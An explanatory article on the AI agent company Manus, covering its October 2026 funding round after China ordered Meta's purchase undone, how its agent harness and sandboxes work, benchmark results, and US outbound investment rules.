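# Manus's October 2026 funding round after its forced separation from Meta

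## What did Manus announce in October 2026, and what kind of company is it?

On 8 October 2026 Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus, announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors. Manus is an AI agent, which is software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in steps, using tools such as a browser, files and code. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought the company in December 2025 for a reported price of more than $2 billion. China ordered the sale undone in April 2026, and the founders and earlier investors then bought the company back, which allowed it to raise money from outside investors again.

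The announcement was a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026), a brief for a Chinese business daily, identifies the company behind the post as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology Co. The full name matters because "Butterfly Effect" can refer to either a Beijing company that dates from 2022 or a Singapore company that dates from about 2023. The Beijing company made the announcement, but that does not establish which of the two issued the new shares.

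Reuters reported the same facts, and AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) carries its text (the figure in the headline is in Singapore dollars). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, joined by three existing investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. Several other outlets, including the newsletter Newcomer, reported the round, but the company had published very little for any of them to work from. 第一财经's *Manus完成超5亿美元新一轮融资* (2026) is two sentences long. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) notes that the company disclosed neither its valuation nor how it plans to use the money. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, traces the $4 billion valuation in many headlines to a Bloomberg report from September, when the round was still under negotiation.

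Meta's purchase of Manus had closed, although some coverage describes it as a proposal or a failed attempt. In the week of the Chinese order, the technology news outlet The Information reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that Benchmark had already passed its proceeds from the sale on to its own investors. Benchmark is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that had a stake in Manus. The list of investors in the new round shows how complete the reversal was. At the time of the purchase, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that no Chinese ownership in Manus would continue, but the Chinese backers in question, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, all invested in the October round. *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (Stenlund, 2026) notes that this round is the company's first since the buyback.

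### What an agent does

If someone asks an ordinary chatbot to plan a week in Lisbon, it replies with a written itinerary. An agent given the same request can open airline and hotel websites, compare prices, put the options in a spreadsheet and, if the user has provided a means of payment, book the trip. The model selects a step, runs it with one of its tools and uses the result to choose the next one, until it marks the task as finished.

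*Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, a notice from Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the sale, lists market research, coding and data analysis as typical tasks for Manus. The list is a fair guide to what the company sells, but not to how well the product works. Manus is a "general" agent, meaning the company did not build it for a single trade such as programming or customer service. In *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投*, 张 reports that Xiao Hong, the chief executive, compares this to selling computers, which buyers can use for work, creative projects or entertainment as they choose.

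Since late September 2026, the company has also offered Cue, a separate app for personal errands. According to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026), Cue gives an agent its own phone number and digital wallet, and the user sets the agent's budget.

### The founders and the road to Manus

OODA Loop names Manus's three founders as Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao. Press coverage is mostly about Xiao. He comes from Ji'an in Jiangxi province and studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). His first business, also in Wuhan, made software tools. Ji was the company's chief scientist when Manus launched.

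Butterfly Effect was founded in 2022 and opened a branch that year in Optics Valley, Wuhan's technology district. The team at one point had more than 50 people. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, gives 2016 as the founding year, perhaps because it counts Xiao's earlier business.

The new company's first product was Monica, a browser extension (a small program that adds functions to a web browser). Monica let people use AI models from several developers through a single interface. The developers supplied the models, and Butterfly Effect sold a more convenient way to use them. Manus is a far more ambitious product, but it is also software built around language models.

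It is less clear when the company turned from Monica to Manus. Deutscher writes that it raised $10 million in 2024 and then refocused on what became Manus, while Sacra dates the $10 million to January 2023. The money looks like backing for the agent if it came in 2024, but like backing for Monica if it came in January 2023, well over a year before the change of plan. The two sources agree on the amount, and Sacra's total of $85 million in funding up to 2025 equals that $10 million plus the $75 million raised after the launch.

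The company launched Manus on 6 March 2025, by invitation only. Its demonstration video showed the agent screening job candidates, planning holidays and analysing stock portfolios, according to an account a year later in the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC. The company claimed that Manus outperformed Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Videos of Manus at work spread quickly, and people without an invitation tried to buy one. China Money Network repeats a report that invitation codes sold for millions of yuan on a resale platform. That was probably not a typical price, but demand was strong enough to attract Benchmark, which led a $75 million investment in April 2025.

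(Sacra has a different chronology here as well, with a free, invitation-only test version running throughout 2024 and paid plans from March 2025. The paid plans may well be right. A year of earlier testing does not fit easily with the other accounts, in which the invitations begin with the March launch.)

### Rounds, valuations and run rates

In a venture funding round, a young company sells new shares to investment firms. The company can spend the cash on staff, computing or marketing. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. In an acquisition like Meta's, the buyer instead pays the existing shareholders for their shares, and the company itself may receive nothing.

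The lead investor in a round negotiates the price and main terms with the company and usually invests the most. Other investors then decide whether to join on those terms. Two firms can share the role, as Boyu and IDG did in October.

A valuation is the price that a deal puts on the whole company. Suppose two founders own all of a software firm, and an investor offers to put $2 million into it. They agree that the firm is worth $8 million before the investment, which is its pre-money valuation. The investment raises the firm's value to $10 million, the post-money valuation, and gives the investor a fifth of the company. If they had agreed on a post-money valuation of $8 million instead, the same $2 million would have bought a quarter.

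News reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, and the difference can noticeably change the share of the company that new investors get. StrictlyVC puts the valuation in Benchmark's 2025 round at $500 million. At that figure, $75 million of new money would amount to 15% of Manus if the valuation was post-money and about 13% if it was pre-money.

In the dentist example, the investor paid $2 million for a fifth of the business, and the $10 million valuation is that price multiplied by five. Investors in a funding round also commonly get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if the company later sells for a low price, and they will accept a higher headline valuation in return. The reported $4 billion is about double Meta's price, as Deutscher and China Money Network say, but Meta's price was for the entire company, while a $4 billion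 valuation would be extrapolated from what a few investors paid for a minority of the shares.

Manus sells subscriptions, which Sacra lists at $19 to $199 a month. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is current subscription income scaled up to a year. A company with 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month takes in $20,000 a month, so its ARR is $240,000. A revenue run rate scales up *all* current revenue, including one-off purchases. If the same customers also spent $5,000 on extra credits that month, the run rate would be $300,000, even if none of them ever bought credits again.

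Both figures are projections. If half of the subscribers cancel after the first month and nobody replaces them, the company will collect $130,000 in subscriptions over the year, a little over half of the ARR it could truthfully have announced at the start. The best-known figure for Manus is an ARR of $100 million, which China Money Network says it reached within eight months of the March 2025 launch. That means subscriptions were bringing in roughly $8.3 million a month by then, not that customers had paid the company $100 million.

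### Main events, 2022 to October 2026

Published accounts differ on a few of the later dates. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) is dated 12 August, and MLex's *Manus confirms Meta separation, outlines user-data deletion plan* places the company's confirmation nearly four months after the Chinese order, which also points to August. But 杨 (2026), in *Manus官宣5亿美元新一轮融资*, reports that Manus officially announced its independence on 1 September. Most likely the company announced the change in August and made it on 1 September. For the release of Manus 2.0, the first major update since the split, 张 gives 29 September. 杨 and 凤凰网 both give 28 September and cite the company's own post from that day, so the table uses that date.

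Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), an Associated Press report from 30 December, covers Meta's purchase of Manus. China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that houses the office for security review of foreign investment, ordered the purchase reversed.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Butterfly Effect starts up and opens a Wuhan branch | Deutscher; 凤凰网 |
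| 6 March 2025 | Manus launches, by invitation only | Deutscher (month) |
| April 2025 | Benchmark leads a $75 million round | Deutscher; StrictlyVC |
| Mid-2025 | Manus moves its team to Singapore, closes most of its China operations and cuts jobs | China Money Network |
| December 2025 | Meta buys Manus, and the sale closes | Fortune; The Information |
| January 2026 | China's commerce ministry begins to examine the sale | China Money Network |
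| 27 April 2026 | The NDRC's review office prohibits the investment and orders the parties to undo it | 凤凰网 |
| June 2026 | Meta completes the operational split by 11 June; reports emerge of a planned buyback | Sacra; 凤凰网 |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus formally returns to independent operation, after notice in August | 杨; CNA |
| 28 September 2026 | Manus 2.0 and Cue come out, for users outside China | 杨; 张 |
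| 8 October 2026 | Butterfly Effect announces a round of more than $500 million | AsiaOne |

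## How does the Manus agent work?

Manus runs on language models that other companies train. Its engineers write the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. The agent normally works on a virtual computer in the cloud, so a user can close their laptop and come back for the result.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Manus to compare the prices of five bookkeeping programs and publish the comparison as a web page. Manus first starts a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer that runs on a server in a data centre. The company calls it the sandbox. According to a guide Manus published in January 2026, each task gets its own sandbox, with a network connection, a file system, a browser and other programs. The agent has full control of the machine. It could even erase the disk, and Manus would then start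 a replacement without affecting other tasks.

The technology for these machines came from a supplier, E2B. According to Tizkova's case study on E2B's own site, *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, Manus first tried Docker, a common system for packaging programs. Docker took 10 to 20 seconds to start and did not offer a full operating system, whereas an E2B machine starts in about 150 milliseconds. Manus runs E2B's software on its own servers.

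In the version Tizkova describes, a planner agent then breaks the request into subtasks, and executor agents carry them out with 27 tools. In this example, the subtasks might be to find each program's pricing page, copy the prices into a file, write the web page and put it online. Yong Qian, an early user whom Fortune (2025) quoted within a week of the launch, said Manus "creates a task list, performs each step one by one" and fixes problems as they come up.

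Ji (2025), *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a July post by Manus's chief scientist, describes the loop that the agent follows. The harness sends the model a block of text called the context, which contains the instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of everything done so far. The model returns a tool call, a short structured command such as one to open a web address. The harness runs the command on the virtual machine, adds the command and its result to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back to the model for the next step. At the time of the post, an average task took about 50 tool calls.

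If one of the pricing pages requires a login or a CAPTCHA, the agent can pause and ask the user to take over. At the end, the user receives the finished files or a link to the website. In October 2025 Manus reported that the average task took just under four minutes, down from 15 minutes in April. Only the company has published that figure, and part of the drop could come from a change in what users asked for.

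An idle sandbox goes to sleep with its files intact. Manus may delete it after 7 days of sleep for free users or 21 days for Pro subscribers. If the user returns to the task after the sandbox is deleted, Manus builds a new one and restores the uploads and finished work, but not the temporary files or intermediate code.

Until March 2026, the agent worked entirely in the cloud. Manus's *Introducing My Computer* then announced a desktop version that can also work with the files and programs on a user's machine.

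### Other companies' models

The first version of Manus used Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba's Qwen and other models, according to *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Ji writes that the founders considered training their own model on top of a freely available one instead. At his previous start-up, he had trained language models from scratch, but they became irrelevant "overnight" when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

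The other reason was speed. Training and testing a model could take weeks for each round of changes, while Ji says the team can ship an improvement to the harness in hours. Ji also wants Manus to benefit from progress in models, and this approach lets it switch to a better one when it comes out.

Manus can also use several models within one task. In an October 2026 post about its plan for business teams, reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), the company says it picks the best language model for each part of a job. It doesn't say which models it currently uses for which parts.

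### Context engineering

Ji calls the work on the harness "context engineering", meaning the choice and arrangement of the text that the model receives at each step. Most of his advice concerns cost. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. The harness sends the full record at every step and the model answers with one short command, so Manus was feeding its models about 100 tokens for every token they produced.

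Much of that input is repeated, and model providers charge less for repeated text. A language model's calculations for each token depend only on the text up to that point. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored calculations for that text, called the KV-cache, and compute only the rest. According to Ji, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens for new input in 2025 and $0.30 for cached input.

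For illustration, suppose a task's instructions, tool descriptions and request total 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of commands and results. The first call to the model sends 10,000 tokens, the second 11,000, and the fiftieth 59,000. The 50 calls send 1,725,000 tokens in total, only 59,000 of which had not been sent in an earlier call.

| Input at 2025 prices | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
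|---|---|---|---|
| With the cache: new text | 59,000 | $3.00 | $0.18 |
| With the cache: repeated text | 1,666,000 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| Without the cache: all text | 1,725,000 | $3.00 | $5.18 |

The same task costs about $0.68 with the cache and $5.18 without it, excluding charges for the model's output and any cache storage. A small mistake can lose that saving, and Ji gives the example of putting the time, to the second, at the start of the instructions. The time changes with every call, so none of the text after it matches the stored version, and the provider charges full price for nearly everything. He therefore advises developers to keep the opening text fixed and add only to the end of the record.

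The same reasoning affects how Manus handles tools. An agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to pick the wrong one, but removing those that the current step doesn't need causes two problems. The tool descriptions sit near the start of the context, so any change to them makes the cache useless from that point on. The model can also produce faulty commands if the record still mentions a tool that has been removed.

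Manus instead leaves all the tool descriptions in place and blocks the model from choosing some of the tools. A model writes by scoring every possible next token, and the harness can rule out tokens that would begin an unwanted command. The tool names make this easier because all browser commands start with "browser" and all terminal commands start with "shell". The harness can therefore confine the model to one group by fixing only the first few characters of its answer.

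Long tasks can also produce more text than a model can take in. In mid-2025, leading models accepted 128,000 tokens or more, but a few long web pages or PDF files could use up much of that. Ji writes that models tend to get worse well before the limit. Summarising old material saves space but may discard a detail the agent needs ten steps later. Manus treats the sandbox's file system as the agent's long-term memory. The harness can drop a web page or document from the context as long as it keeps the page's address or the file's location, since the agent can open either one again.

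The model can also lose track of the goal. After 40 steps, the user's request is far back in the context, and models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long text. For complex tasks, Manus keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it goes, ticking off what it has finished. The main purpose of the list is to repeat the plan at the end of the context, where it has more influence on the next step.

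Failed steps, such as a command and the error message it returned, stay in the record too, because Ji found that models repeat a mistake less often when the failed attempt and its result remain in view. Repeating successful steps can also cause problems. When Manus reviews 20 résumés in a row, the model may start to copy the pattern of its earlier reviews instead of judging each candidate, so the harness slightly varies the wording and format of the record.

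The post gives no measurements of how much any of these techniques improves results. Ji presents them as what worked for his team, which had rebuilt the harness four times by then, and says that none of it is universal truth. The cache arithmetic is easy to check, though, and is enough to explain several of the rules. *The Harness Effect* (Sayed Ali, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly, for business software in general, that the harness's design determines how many tokens an agent uses, and that falling prices per token have hidden how quickly total spending grows.

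### Wide Research and Cloud Computer

A single agent works through its steps in sequence, which suits comparing five products better than comparing 250. Manus introduced Wide Research for larger jobs on 31 July 2025. *Wide Research: Beyond the Context Window*, a company post from October 2025, describes a main agent that splits the request into independent pieces, such as one company to research per piece, and starts a sub-agent for each. Every sub-agent has its own virtual machine, a full set of tools and an empty context. The sub-agents run at the same time and report only to the main agent, which combines their results.

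Manus's *Introducing Wide Research* describes each sub-agent as a complete copy of Manus that can take on any kind of task. Some other multi-agent systems instead give each agent a fixed role, such as manager, programmer or designer. By October 2026 Manus was advertising that a single task could use hundreds of sub-agents.

Manus says that when one agent researches a long list, its work gets vaguer from about the sixth item, and it begins to make things up from about the ninth. The company says its design prevents this. A fresh context for each item would plausibly help, and an error in one sub-agent's work can't spread to the others. But Manus published no test to support those thresholds, and only Manus has claimed that the fiftieth item gets the same care as the first. VentureBeat's coverage of the launch described the advantage over a single research agent as implied by the company.

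Manus advises against using Wide Research when each step depends on the one before, and for lists of fewer than ten items, where a single agent costs less. The sub-agents also can't share findings with each other, so if two of them find conflicting figures for the same market, only the main agent can detect the conflict.

Manus's ordinary sandbox is temporary, so the company also offers Cloud Computer, a virtual machine that stays on permanently and keeps its files between tasks (*Introducing Cloud Computer*, 30 April 2026). A user can have Manus set up a bot that answers messages in a team's chat at any hour, or create a sales database and update it every Friday. The machine runs Ubuntu, a free operating system, and has no graphical desktop, so Manus operates it through typed commands. Each task still begins in a temporary sandbox, and Manus switches to the Cloud Computer if the work requires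 it. If a customer stops paying, Manus deletes the working files, but finished reports remain in the chat history.

(Some coverage of Manus 2.0 lists Cloud Computer among the new features. The product was five months old by then, and the September release mainly gave it more to do.)

### Manus 2.0, Manus Flex and Cue

Manus 2.0 came out on 28 September 2026 with a new harness called Cascade. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email, phone and wallet* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that Cascade uses 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, takes 28.2% less time per task and costs 32% less to run. Manus says these figures come from "one tested configuration" but has not said which tasks or models that involved, so they may not hold for an average customer. The figures imply that the cost per token fell by about 11%, which more use of the cache, cheaper models or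 less time on the virtual machines could explain.

Cascade starts each project with few tools and adds specialised ones as needed. This seems to go against Ji's advice in 2025, when his team found that adding tools in the middle of a task invalidated the cache. A harness can avoid the problem, for example by putting the instructions for a new tool at the end of the context, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. Manus has not explained which method Cascade uses.

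The release also lets users edit the agent's results themselves. The desktop app, now called Manus Studio, includes a video editor that keeps captions, music and clips on separate layers, so a user can replace a song without having the agent generate the whole video again. A similar tool for games lets people edit characters and scenes by hand, and a Cloud Computer can host a multiplayer game's server. Another new feature, Automations, lets an incoming email or a calendar event start a task. Previously, users could only schedule tasks for set times.

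Manus Flex, launched on 29 September, lets users connect their own account with a model provider through an API key, a code that identifies the account to be charged. Until then, Manus had chosen the models and included their cost in the credits it sold. With Flex, the provider bills the user directly for the model, while Manus continues to charge credits for the virtual machines and other services. Customers can now judge whether what Manus adds to the model is worth its price. The first partners are OpenRouter, Fireworks and Modal, which each give access to a range of models.

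Cue, the app for personal errands, runs on the same infrastructure as Manus. Each Cue agent has its own email address and computer, in addition to its phone number and wallet. It can send messages, take the user's calls and leave a summary, and pay for things within its budget. Several agents can share a group chat and pass work to each other. In the company's example, one looks for venues for a launch event in New York, another makes a shortlist, and a third drafts the presentation. At a restaurant, the user can scan a QR code and have an agent order the food.

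The budget limits how much an agent can spend by mistake, but the launch announcement doesn't describe an equivalent limit on mistaken emails or phone calls. At launch, Cue was free but required an invitation code, and its iPhone version was waiting for Apple's approval.

Wallstreetcn's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue* reports that Manus was recruiting a team to work with Chinese model makers on a product for the Chinese market.

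### Is Manus a thin layer over other firms' models?

Doubts about Manus's originality began with its launch. Fast Feed's *What you need to know about Manus*, a summary of a March 2025 article, describes the product as a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen, and leaves open whether it was new or just a different combination of existing technology. If a product is mostly a thin layer over models that anyone can rent, both competitors and the firms that make the models can copy it.

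The arrangement with E2B partly supports the critics. According to Tizkova, Manus took half a day to start using E2B's system, while building its own would have taken three to five full-time engineers months. So at that stage Manus relied on virtual-computer technology and models that other start-ups could also get.

Ji's post in effect answers the critics, although it doesn't mention them. He accepts that the models belong to others, but argues that however capable a model is, an agent still needs memory, an environment to act in and feedback from that environment. On this view, the value lies in many small design decisions that a team discovers by trial and error, although by publishing a list of them he made them easier to copy.

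Test results are a better guide than either argument, but many of the impressive ones come from Manus itself. CIW News's *Manus AI* repeats the company's claims that Manus had the best results at every level of GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, and that it had processed 147 trillion tokens and started 80 million virtual machines. The token and virtual machine counts measure how much people used Manus rather than how well it worked.

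The most useful independent test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. The researchers collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave six AI agents the same instructions and files. Human evaluators then compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

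Manus came first, with 2.5% of projects accepted, followed by Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%. The accepted projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. First place means little by itself, because 2.5% is about six projects and 2.1% is about five. The evaluators also compared the agents' work in pairs, which captures differences between failed attempts. Manus led there too, and its score implies that evaluators would prefer its work to Sonnet 4.5's about 60% of the time. The other models ran in general-purpose harnesses that the researchers supplied, so the result is modest evidence that Manus's own harness improved its results.

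Other tests give mixed evidence on how much a harness matters. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two harnesses, and it scored 1.7% in one and 0.8% in the other. But imec, a Belgian research institute, found little difference in accuracy when it ran two open models in three harnesses in 2026. Every combination solved between 44% and 52% of 64 tasks. Token use varied more. One combination produced about 2.1 million output tokens, while most of the others produced 3 to 4 million for about the same accuracy. If that holds more widely, a good harness may reduce Manus's costs more than it improves the quality of its work.

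Manus has since lost its lead on the Remote Labor Index. The table combines July 2026 results from Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with details of the newer tests from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Harness | Projects accepted | Approximate number of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
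| Manus 1.0 and Manus 1.5 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Manus | 2.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's Codex | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's Claude Code | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's Claude Code | 15.8% | 38 |

The comparison is uneven. Scale Labs describes a limit of $30 per project in its standard setup, while the three newest models had up to 24 hours and a limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also had a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Manus 1.6 dates from December 2025 and was compared with models released months later.

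Still, the results show that Manus is under pressure from companies that build both models and harnesses. The strongest agents in the table pair a new model with a harness from the same company, and Mazeika and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that closer integration of the two would improve performance. Manus should also benefit from new models, since it can adopt them. Whether it does depends on how Manus 2.0 performs against Claude Code or Codex when both run the same model on the same budget, and the July leaderboard predates Manus 2.0.

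## What did Meta buy in December 2025, and from whom?

Meta bought all of Manus at the end of December 2025 from its founders and investors, who included three Chinese firms and Benchmark. By then Benchmark's investment had raised questions in Washington, and Manus had moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore.

### The owners before the sale

Manus's early backers were the Chinese firms ZhenFund (which specialises in very young companies), HSG, and Tencent (the owner of WeChat). HSG used to be the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm. According to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025), Sequoia cut ties with HSG after years of criticism in the United States that also helped bring about the investment rules Benchmark later faced.

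Benchmark joined them in April 2025 by leading the $75 million round. The firm makes relatively few investments, and its earlier ones include eBay, Uber and Snap, so its choice of a Chinese start-up drew more attention than the sum alone would have. Nobody has published a full list of Manus's shareholders.

The parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands and had employees in the US, Singapore, Japan and China, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Chinese start-ups often use a Cayman parent because it lets foreign funds buy shares under a legal system they know. The Beijing and Singapore companies that share the name Butterfly Effect were probably its subsidiaries.

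### Benchmark and the US investment rules

The US government has long screened foreign purchases of American companies, and it now also restricts American investment in some Chinese ones through the Outbound Investment Security Program. President Biden ordered the restrictions in 2023, and they took effect on 2 January 2025, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

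Under these rules, an American investor has to check whether the company has a close enough connection to China and whether it works on semiconductors, quantum technology or certain kinds of AI. If both are true, the rules either prohibit the investment or require the investor to notify the Treasury Department.

The investor must notify Treasury if the Chinese company develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 calculations, and can't invest if the figure is above 10^25. Systems for military use or mass surveillance face restrictions however much computing power was used to train them. Investors assess their own investments against these rules, without applying for approval, and Treasury can question their assessment afterwards.

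Semafor reported on 9 May 2025 that Treasury was questioning Benchmark's assessment. Two people familiar with the matter said the department had asked whether the rules covered the Manus investment and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not notified Treasury, and both declined to comment. Mondaq's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started* quotes lawyers who had heard of inquiries to American investors more generally, so Benchmark may have been one of several.

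The inquiry followed public criticism from other investors. Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of Lux Capital, wrote that the investment "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Founders Fund, wrote that he wasn't calling Benchmark's partners Chinese assets, but that they were certainly assets *to* China. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, asked who thought it was a good idea for Americans to "subsidize our biggest adversary in AI". In his view, China's Communist Party would use the technology to challenge the US economically and militarily (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*).

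Several US law firms had advised Benchmark that the rules didn't apply. They said Manus was not really a Chinese company because its parent was in the Cayman Islands, part of its staff worked elsewhere, and it kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies. They also said Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on existing AI models, and did not develop its own models.

The argument about nationality looks weak. According to Clifford Chance (2025), the rules cover companies located in China or subject to its jurisdiction, as well as companies that those own or control or that have some other relevant connection to them. A Cayman registration doesn't settle whether the rules covered Manus, which still had its headquarters in Beijing at the time. The location of its servers matters for users' privacy, but has little to do with whether an American fund is financing a Chinese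 company.

The wrapper argument is better, because Anthropic and Alibaba had done the expensive training that the thresholds measure, but it has weaknesses. Semafor reports that Manus fine-tuned some of the models (trained them further for its own purposes). Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, had also written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and in 2024 he had published open models in an attempt to reproduce the reasoning of OpenAI's o1.

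Semafor also pointed out that recent progress in AI had come less from training and more from better ways of running models, which is close to what Manus does. That is more relevant to the rules' purpose, which is to keep American money from advancing sensitive technology in China, than to whether Manus met their definitions. Semafor thought Benchmark might have a legitimate case, since $75 million doesn't buy much AI research, but wanted the government to vet the investment anyway.

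Neither Treasury nor Benchmark has announced how the inquiry ended.

### The rules in late 2026

The 2025 rules are still in force, but Treasury is preparing to replace them. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, the month of Meta's purchase, through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. According to Orrick, the act changed nothing immediately and gave Treasury until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations. Treasury published its proposed regulations on 22 October 2026, two weeks after Manus announced its new funding.

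| | In force since January 2025 | Proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Technologies | Semiconductors, quantum technology, certain AI systems | The same fields, plus supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology |
| Investment in Chinese AI developers | Banned, notifiable or unrestricted, depending on the system | Banned for developers of any AI system |
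| Status | Applies until new rules take effect | Open for comment until 7 December 2026 |

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes the change for AI developers, and US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) gives the deadline. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", a term President Trump prefers. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the prohibitions as unusually broad for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

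The rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). The stock exclusion presumably covers only shares traded on an exchange, since a venture round is also a purchase of stock.

If Treasury adopts the proposal, an investor in Benchmark's position could no longer rely on the amount of computing power behind a model. It could still argue that a company building software around other firms' models doesn't "develop" an AI system, but whether that argument succeeds would depend on the final definitions.

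Enforcement may also have become stricter since 2025, when the rules had hardly been tested. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that a company was fined $200,000 in July 2026 for failing to report its subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

### The move to Singapore

Manus began to consider leaving China soon after the Benchmark round. Two people familiar with the discussions told The Information that Manus's leaders were talking about a new headquarters abroad. The founders and some investors also discussed splitting the business into one company for China and another, Manus, that would sell only outside China. The Information took this as a sign that the company didn't want its Chinese roots to limit its business in the US.

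Manus moved its headquarters and core team from Beijing to Singapore and restructured its ownership, according to Loizos's *The Least Surprising Chapter of the Manus Story*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms buys Manus to bolster its agentic AI skillset* (2025) dates the move to the summer of 2025. Manus also closed most of its business in China and dismissed staff there. The company has not said how many people moved or how many lost their jobs.

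Smith attributes the move to international expansion. That fits with wanting to avoid trouble in the US, because a company that depends on American models, investors and customers can't easily expand abroad while American officials treat it as Chinese. The Treasury inquiry would have added to the pressure, but the idea of a foreign headquarters came up at about the same time, so it's hard to say that one caused the other.

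Manus's separation from China was also incomplete. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG still had stakes when Meta bought the company, and Meta promised in December that Manus would "discontinue its services and operations in China", which implies that some remained. Relocating may have made Manus easier for an American company to buy, but China still claimed authority over the sale.

### The terms of Meta's purchase

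Meta and Manus announced the sale on 29 December 2025, and it appears to have closed the same day. The parties to a large acquisition usually sign an agreement first and close weeks or months later, often after regulators have approved it. The buyer pays and takes ownership only at closing.

Early reports disagreed about whether the sale had closed. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reported that Meta "has agreed to buy" the company after about 10 days of negotiations. *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* described the purchase as "pending government approval". According to Fortune, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had closed the deal.

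The companies' statements support the Journal's report. Manus said in its announcement that it was "now part of Meta". Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, wrote the same day that Manus "has joined Meta", in a post that TestingCatalog's *Meta acquires Manus to expand its AI agents platform* reproduces. The acquisition was therefore complete, and Meta had owned Manus for about four months when China prohibited the investment in April 2026.

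Meta never disclosed the price. Bloomberg's unnamed sources put it at more than $2 billion, and *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* cites the Journal for a range of $2 billion to $3 billion. Even $2 billion is four times the reported $500 million valuation in the Benchmark round eight months earlier. At that price, the investors who put in $75 million would have received roughly $260 million to $300 million, if they still held the 13% to 15% that the earlier valuation implies and the sellers divided the price in proportion to their shares. The parties haven't said how they divided it or whether part of it was meant to retain employees.

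About 100 employees came with the company, according to Smith. Manus said it would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website. Xiao Hong said that joining Meta would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made". Such promises are common in acquisitions, and the new owner can withdraw them.

Xiao's position at Meta is less certain. *Manus Joins Meta*, a January 2026 post on a forum for British investment professionals, says he would join Meta's leadership under Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer. If so, Xiao reported to Meta's business side rather than to Wang's AI researchers.

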